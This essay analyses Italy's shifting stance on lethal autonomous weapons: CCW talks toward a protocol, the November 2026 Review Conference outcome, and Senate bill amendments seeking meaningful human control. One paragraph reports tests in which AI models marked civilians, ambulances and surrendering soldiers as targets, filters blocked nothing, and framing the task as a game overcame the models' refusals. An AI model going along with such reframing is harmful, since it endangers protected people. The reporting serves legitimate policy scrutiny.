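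The resolution described an "urgent need" to deal with the challenges of autonomous weapons and expressed concern that they could start an arms race, lower the threshold for conflict and spread to armed groups outside any government's control. The network had raised all these concerns in 2013. Italy had now endorsed much of the campaign's view of the dangers but not yet its solution, since the resolution did not call for negotiations. The network acknowledged this but thought the vote opened the way to a new international rule. It did not claim in its statement to have persuaded Italy.

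Italy moved closer to the campaign's position under Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition government.

Two years later, the government also supported a treaty as the remedy. During the expert group's September 2025 session, Italy's Permanent Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament wrote in *Italy's Participation in the Second 2025 Session* (2025) that the full application of humanitarian law and the development of norms "towards an Additional Protocol to the CCW" remained at the core of Italy's position. With a group of other states, it had also presented a working paper on the human element, and it wanted "appropriate human control" over a weapon's whole life cycle.

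This is the clearest official statement of support for a treaty. A protocol is itself a treaty, and one on autonomous weapons would be the convention's sixth. The word "remain" suggests that the government had adopted the goal before that session. "Towards" is more cautious, because a state can work towards a protocol for a long time, and the delegation set no deadline. Italy kept its old argument about existing law but now wanted new rules as well, having previously treated that law as a substitute for them.

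The delegation's language in 2026 was vaguer. When the March session opened, Italy's Permanent Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament committed the country, in *Italy's Participation in the Opening of the First 2026 Session* (2026), to "responsible regulation" and the "primacy of the human element". Either a binding protocol or a voluntary code of conduct would fit that description. After the experts agreed on their elements in September, the delegation welcomed a "positive signal" in a divided world and referred to a "possible regulatory instrument".

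Three days after that agreement, at the opening of a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, Ambassador Marchegiani again stressed responsible regulation and the importance of the CCW. *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2026), a summary by Italy's Permanent Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, uses the campaign's favourite phrase, "meaningful human control", whereas Incarnato had preferred "relevant control" in 2018. The new adjective is weak evidence of a change in position, because the delegation used it while describing what the talks should achieve and did not define it.

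A reader of the 2026 notices alone would not learn that Italy wanted a treaty, but this does not mean that Italy had abandoned the protocol. The delegation issued these brief public notices during talks in which any state could block the result, and it may have seen no advantage in publicizing its maximum demand.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

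States agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the head of the ICRC had both wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. Under the new mandate, an instrument is unlikely before 2028.

The mandate is still a small advance. The expert group previously had to agree on elements of a future instrument, and states have now promised to work on the instrument itself. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the mandate a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which is probably about right. The consensus rule remains, so any state can still block a binding text in 2028.

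Farge reported that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia seems to have done the most to weaken the result, by raising procedural objections and resisting the word "negotiate". In the opinion column *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l'umanità*, Haski (2026) found the three countries' opposition unsurprising, since all three were fighting wars in which their forces already used AI. He thought China was just as reluctant to accept limits but could leave the veto to Russia and the United States and keep its reputation as a leader of the global south.

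Haski wrote that the three had prevented a ban that more than a hundred countries wanted. This overstates what the majority asked for, since binding rules need not mean a total ban.

Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo called the mandate "watered down" (*annacquato*) and blamed the United States and Russia. The description is fair, and Farge also used it in a news report. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots warned that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk. According to Haski, her coalition also complained that the conference had shut out opponents of automated killing. Cancelling the formal meetings may have made this worse, since diplomats usually hold informal consultations behind closed doors.

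### What Italy asked for

The best evidence of Italy's position at the conference is indirect. On 2 December the newspaper La Notizia published Giulio Cavalli's article *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia* (Cavalli, 2026), which drew on the network's account of a provisional count by Stop Killer Robots. The count placed Italy among the countries that wanted a binding negotiation to finish within a year but were open to "mixed instruments". By the end of the article, Cavalli had dropped the qualifications and stated that Italy had asked for a treaty within a year.

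Campaigners compile such a count from what delegations say in meetings, and they have to decide how to classify ambiguous speeches. Cavalli did not explain what a mixed instrument is, but it presumably combines binding rules with voluntary ones. If so, Italy might accept a text that makes a few prohibitions binding and leaves the details of human control to each government. The campaign could hardly call that a victory, since so much of its case rests on human control.

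The delegation's statements support part of the count. Italy wanted norms towards a protocol in September 2025, so it could easily have asked for binding negotiations in November 2026. But the delegation's notices from September 2025 to September 2026 contain no date for finishing a treaty, whether one year or any other. The safest conclusion is that Italy favoured a binding treaty and probably wanted it soon, but that the campaign is the only source for the one-year deadline.

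By then, many other countries also supported a treaty. The seminar's organisers counted 26 countries in favour of a ban in 2018, and the network put the number ready for a treaty in November 2026 at more than 95. The two demands differ, but the counts show how much easier it had become for a European government to side with the campaign. Doing so also carried little risk, because the United States and Russia were likely to block a treaty whatever Italy said. Cavalli doubted that the government would accept at home what it asked for in Geneva, and pointed to the defence bill it had sent to the Senate in September.

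## What still divides them: Italian law, the scope of a ban and the choice of forum

Italy and the campaign both want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but they may not want the same rules. Italy has also shown less interest than the campaign in negotiating without the countries that object. The government has said so little about some of these questions that it may be undecided rather than opposed.

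### Should Italy bind itself before a treaty exists?

A country can restrict its own weapons without waiting for an agreement in Geneva. The network suggested national moratoria in 2013, and the organisers of the 2018 seminar wanted to explore an Italian law. An opportunity came on 10 September 2026, when the government presented Senate bill 2028 on national defence capability.

Romano (2026) explains in *Cyber, cosa c'è nel ddl Difesa per la risposta alle minacce informatiche* that the core of the bill is cyber defence, with a new chain of command and about 1,200 military specialists. Most of the bill is unrelated to autonomous weapons, but Article 5 deals with uncrewed military systems. According to De Robertis (2026), in *La Difesa italiana prepara una legge per cyber e sistemi autonomi*, the August draft covered aircraft, ships and underwater vehicles, clarified the responsibility of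 the armed forces and the Carabinieri for using them, and set rules for emergencies, crises and armed conflicts.

According to Cavalli, the Senate's research service describes the aircraft as under "remote or autonomous" control and says that a naval officer is in charge of a crewless ship even when it operates autonomously. He concludes that the government's text already includes autonomous machines but still does not mention a human who decides whom to hit.

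This goes too far, because a vehicle can be autonomous without being an autonomous weapon. A ship might steer itself across the Mediterranean while a sailor on shore picks every target. The passages Cavalli quotes are about who is in charge of the vehicle, and they neither allow nor forbid software to choose targets. Putting an officer in charge helps address the campaign's complaint that nobody would answer for a wrongful killing, but an officer can be responsible for a ship without being able to follow or stop what it does.

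Three senators from the Greens and Left Alliance, De Cristofaro, Cucchi and Magni, tried to fill the gap with amendments. One would exclude weapons that can select and hit targets without meaningful human control. Zazoom's *Emendamenti al ddl sulla difesa* (2026) describes what is almost certainly the same proposal, though it does not name the senators. In this account, the amendment would ban the use of such devices unless human control is "significant, effective and verifiable".

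"Verifiable" is the most ambitious of these words. The ministry would need to be able to show afterwards that a person had really made the decision, a kind of proof that governments in Geneva have avoided promising. The wording could also ban Dardo, the navy's automatic missile defence, if a crew that watches the system does not count as having significant control. The international campaign would probably allow this defensive weapon, subject to rules.

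Another amendment would require the parliamentary committees to give a binding opinion, by a two-thirds majority, on every new procurement programme. At present parliament mainly examines the government's plans for buying weapons and gives opinions on them, according to a Camera dei deputati file on one programme. L'Indipendente's *Riarmo, la Commissione Difesa approva spese per un miliardo* (2026) reports that in January the defence committees approved seven ministerial decrees worth a total of a billion euros.

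Cavalli does not say whether a two-thirds vote would be needed to approve a programme or to stop one. If approval needed two thirds, the opposition could block any new weapon, autonomous or not, because the governing coalition does not have that many seats. Even a government that fully accepted the ban would have good reason to reject this second amendment.

### What Italian law leaves out

The senators could not rely on Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, law 132 of 2025, because its article 6 excludes what the armed forces do for national defence. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act also excludes systems that are exclusively for military use. Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025) records the debate and final approval of the Italian law on 17 September 2025, the same month Italy's delegation in Geneva supported norms "towards" a protocol.

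Cavalli calls this a double gap, but it is a gap only in the law on AI. Humanitarian law still binds Italian soldiers, and the defence committees still examine new weapons. The preamble to the AI Act also gives a reasonable argument for the exclusion, that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. That argument would be more convincing if the international rules were close, but after the Review Conference they are unlikely before 2028.

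Defence Minister Guido Crosetto explained the bill to the Senate on 1 October. According to Radiocor's *Difesa*, he said that Italian defence law assumed conflict was an exception, confined to a particular place and time, and that this was no longer true. The bill was meant to keep Italy's ability to respond from falling further behind fast-changing threats. Crosetto listed uncrewed systems among its subjects, but Radiocor quotes nothing from him on human control.

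The government has no recorded position on the proposed ban, or on whether Italy should bind itself first. It would probably object that Italy would be giving up an option its adversaries keep, and a concession it could have traded in negotiations. But Ambassador Incarnato said in 2018 that people should make the final decision to use lethal force. If that is still Italian policy, the ban would only turn it into law, and if the ministry objected, it would have to explain which weapon it wanted to keep.

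Its announced plans for AI do not include such a weapon. Carli reports in *A laboratory to test applications* that Crosetto wants a defence AI laboratory working by the end of 2026, with pilot projects in decision support, command, logistics and maintenance. The amendment would not restrict decision support as long as a person had meaningful control over each attack, although decision support is the more pressing problem according to the study that the Foreign Ministry helped to fund.

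Cavalli supports the case for a national rule with tests published on 17 November by Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models. The 14 models repeatedly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets when shown drone images. The providers' filters blocked none of the requests. The models occasionally refused, but telling them it was a game nearly always got them to comply. Vals did not use real weapons, and a military system built for one task might do better or worse. The tests are still a good reason not to leave the matter to the companies that sell the software.

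### Did the network ask for the amendments?

No document shows that it did. The circumstantial evidence is mostly that Magni hosted the network's Senate meeting in January and that his party had already turned the network's proposals on arms exports into amendments. The similar wording proves little, since "meaningful human control" has been a standard phrase in this debate for years.

The known hearings on the bill do not resolve this either. Radio Radicale's *3ª Commissione Affari esteri e difesa del Senato* (2026) lists an admiral and a general as the witnesses on 6 October, and Radio Radicale also lists representatives of the military unions for 8 October. The network could have sent the senators a text without appearing at a hearing. An email, a briefing paper or a statement from one of the three senators would settle the question.

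It is also unclear what happened to the amendments. The Senate's Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee has approved the bill, according to il Giornale's *La Difesa italiana cambia volto* (2026), which reported the vote on 25 November. The majority voted in favour and the opposition abstained. Crosetto and the committee's chairman, Maurizio Gasparri, both said the committee had accepted some of the opposition's proposals, but il Giornale does not specify which.

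A week later Cavalli wrote as if the government had yet to accept the ban. This suggests the committee left the ban out, but he also thought the bill was still in committee, so his information may have been out of date. Romano expected the bill to reach the Senate floor in December. If the senators propose the ban again there, the government will have to give an opinion on it before the vote, which would finally put its position on record. The Chamber of Deputies would then still have to approve the bill.

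### Weapons that target people

The protocol Italy asked for in 2025 would still not meet one of the campaign's main demands if it were based on the text the experts agreed on in September 2026, because that text does not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots complained in August that states had not addressed these weapons, and it wanted negotiators to take them up once formal talks began.

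Part of the argument is moral. In Tgcom24's *Armi letali autonome, van Rooijen (Stop Killer Robots)* (2026), the coalition's director calls the September text a step in the right direction but says that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions crosses a red line.

The other part is practical. A tank is a military object whoever is in it, but a soldier who drops his rifle and surrenders is protected from that moment. Burkhalter (2026) reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the United Nations and the Red Cross worry that a machine may not recognise a protected person, such as a wounded soldier, in real time.

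However, the law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers who are fighting. Under the campaign's proposal, a machine could not fire at infantry storming a base but might be allowed to destroy their truck with twenty of them inside. The rule would also be hard to check, because a software update could let a system built to find vehicles target people too.

This is inconsistent, but states have accepted a similar inconsistency before. The landmine treaty, which Italy joined, bans anti-personnel mines but leaves most anti-vehicle mines legal, although those also kill people. States chose that limit because anti-personnel mines did the most harm to civilians, and they could limit a ban on autonomous weapons for a similar reason.

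Italy has no recorded position on a special prohibition for anti-personnel systems. In 2018 Incarnato wanted to concentrate on offensive systems, which would divide the weapons differently from the campaign's proposal. An automatic gun that guards a base and fires at intruders is defensive, so his approach would probably have left it alone, whereas the campaign would ban it. An aircraft that searches for enemy tanks is offensive, but the campaign would only regulate it. Since then Italy has spoken of "appropriate human control" without distinguishing between people and objects as targets. A diplomat could use that standard to support the prohibition or to argue that it is unnecessary.

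States usually find it easier to give up a weapon before they depend on it, so how hard a ban would be for them to accept depends on whether their armies already have autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots says that such weapons are reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. But Burkhalter writes that at a press conference in August, the United Nations and the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had used weapons that target people without human intervention.

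The defence ministry could clear up much of this for Italy by answering a written question. The programmes that the committees approved in January included "bomb drones", which L'Indipendente does not describe as autonomous. Under the description agreed in Geneva, a drone with an autonomous mode would count as an autonomous weapon even if Italian crews never used that mode. Any deputy or senator could ask whether the bomb drones have such a mode and whether it can pick out people.

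### Inside the CCW or outside it

In its August brief, Stop Killer Robots told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than the forum, and that those who still valued international law should go ahead even if others refused to join. Italy has consistently preferred the CCW, and the protocol it asked for would be part of that convention. Italy has no recorded position on what to do if the CCW remains blocked.

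The best argument for the CCW is that the main military powers belong to it. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would mostly bind countries that are less likely to build these weapons in large numbers. The September text has little substance, but all 128 members accepted it, and critics can hold even Russia to it.

The drawback of including every state was visible at the expert group's session in March 2026, where the draft was getting weaker to satisfy a few. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, reports that the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That wording would shift attention from whether a person could stop the weapon to whether the person meant well. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". Yet a majority was forming, as the number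 of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the same week.

Article 8 of the convention looks like a compromise, because it lets a majority of the parties force a negotiating conference that states outside the CCW could also join. But the article requires such a conference to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention itself by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore argue that they still had a veto over the result, even though they could not stop the conference from meeting.

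A separate process, or one under the UN General Assembly, could avoid that problem. Italy's past choices don't show clearly whether it would take part. It joined the 1997 landmine treaty, which was negotiated outside the CCW, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But when the General Assembly convened talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, Italy stayed away, as did nearly all its NATO allies. Its allies' choices therefore probably matter more to Italy than the forum does. Those allies are divided on autonomous weapons, and Belgium is among those pushing for an instrument that adds to existing law.

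The landmine treaty is also a weaker precedent for the campaign than it was, because, as Burkhalter points out, several countries have recently withdrawn from it. A treaty among willing states can change how armies behave for decades, but some members may leave when they feel threatened. Under such a threat, autonomous weapons would be especially tempting to a small army facing a large one.

Italy can put off the choice while the CCW works towards its new deadline in 2028. It would have to decide sooner if a group of states submitted an Article 8 proposal, because the UN secretary-general would then ask every party, including Italy, for its view. Only governments that agree count towards the majority of 65, so not replying would have the same effect as refusing.
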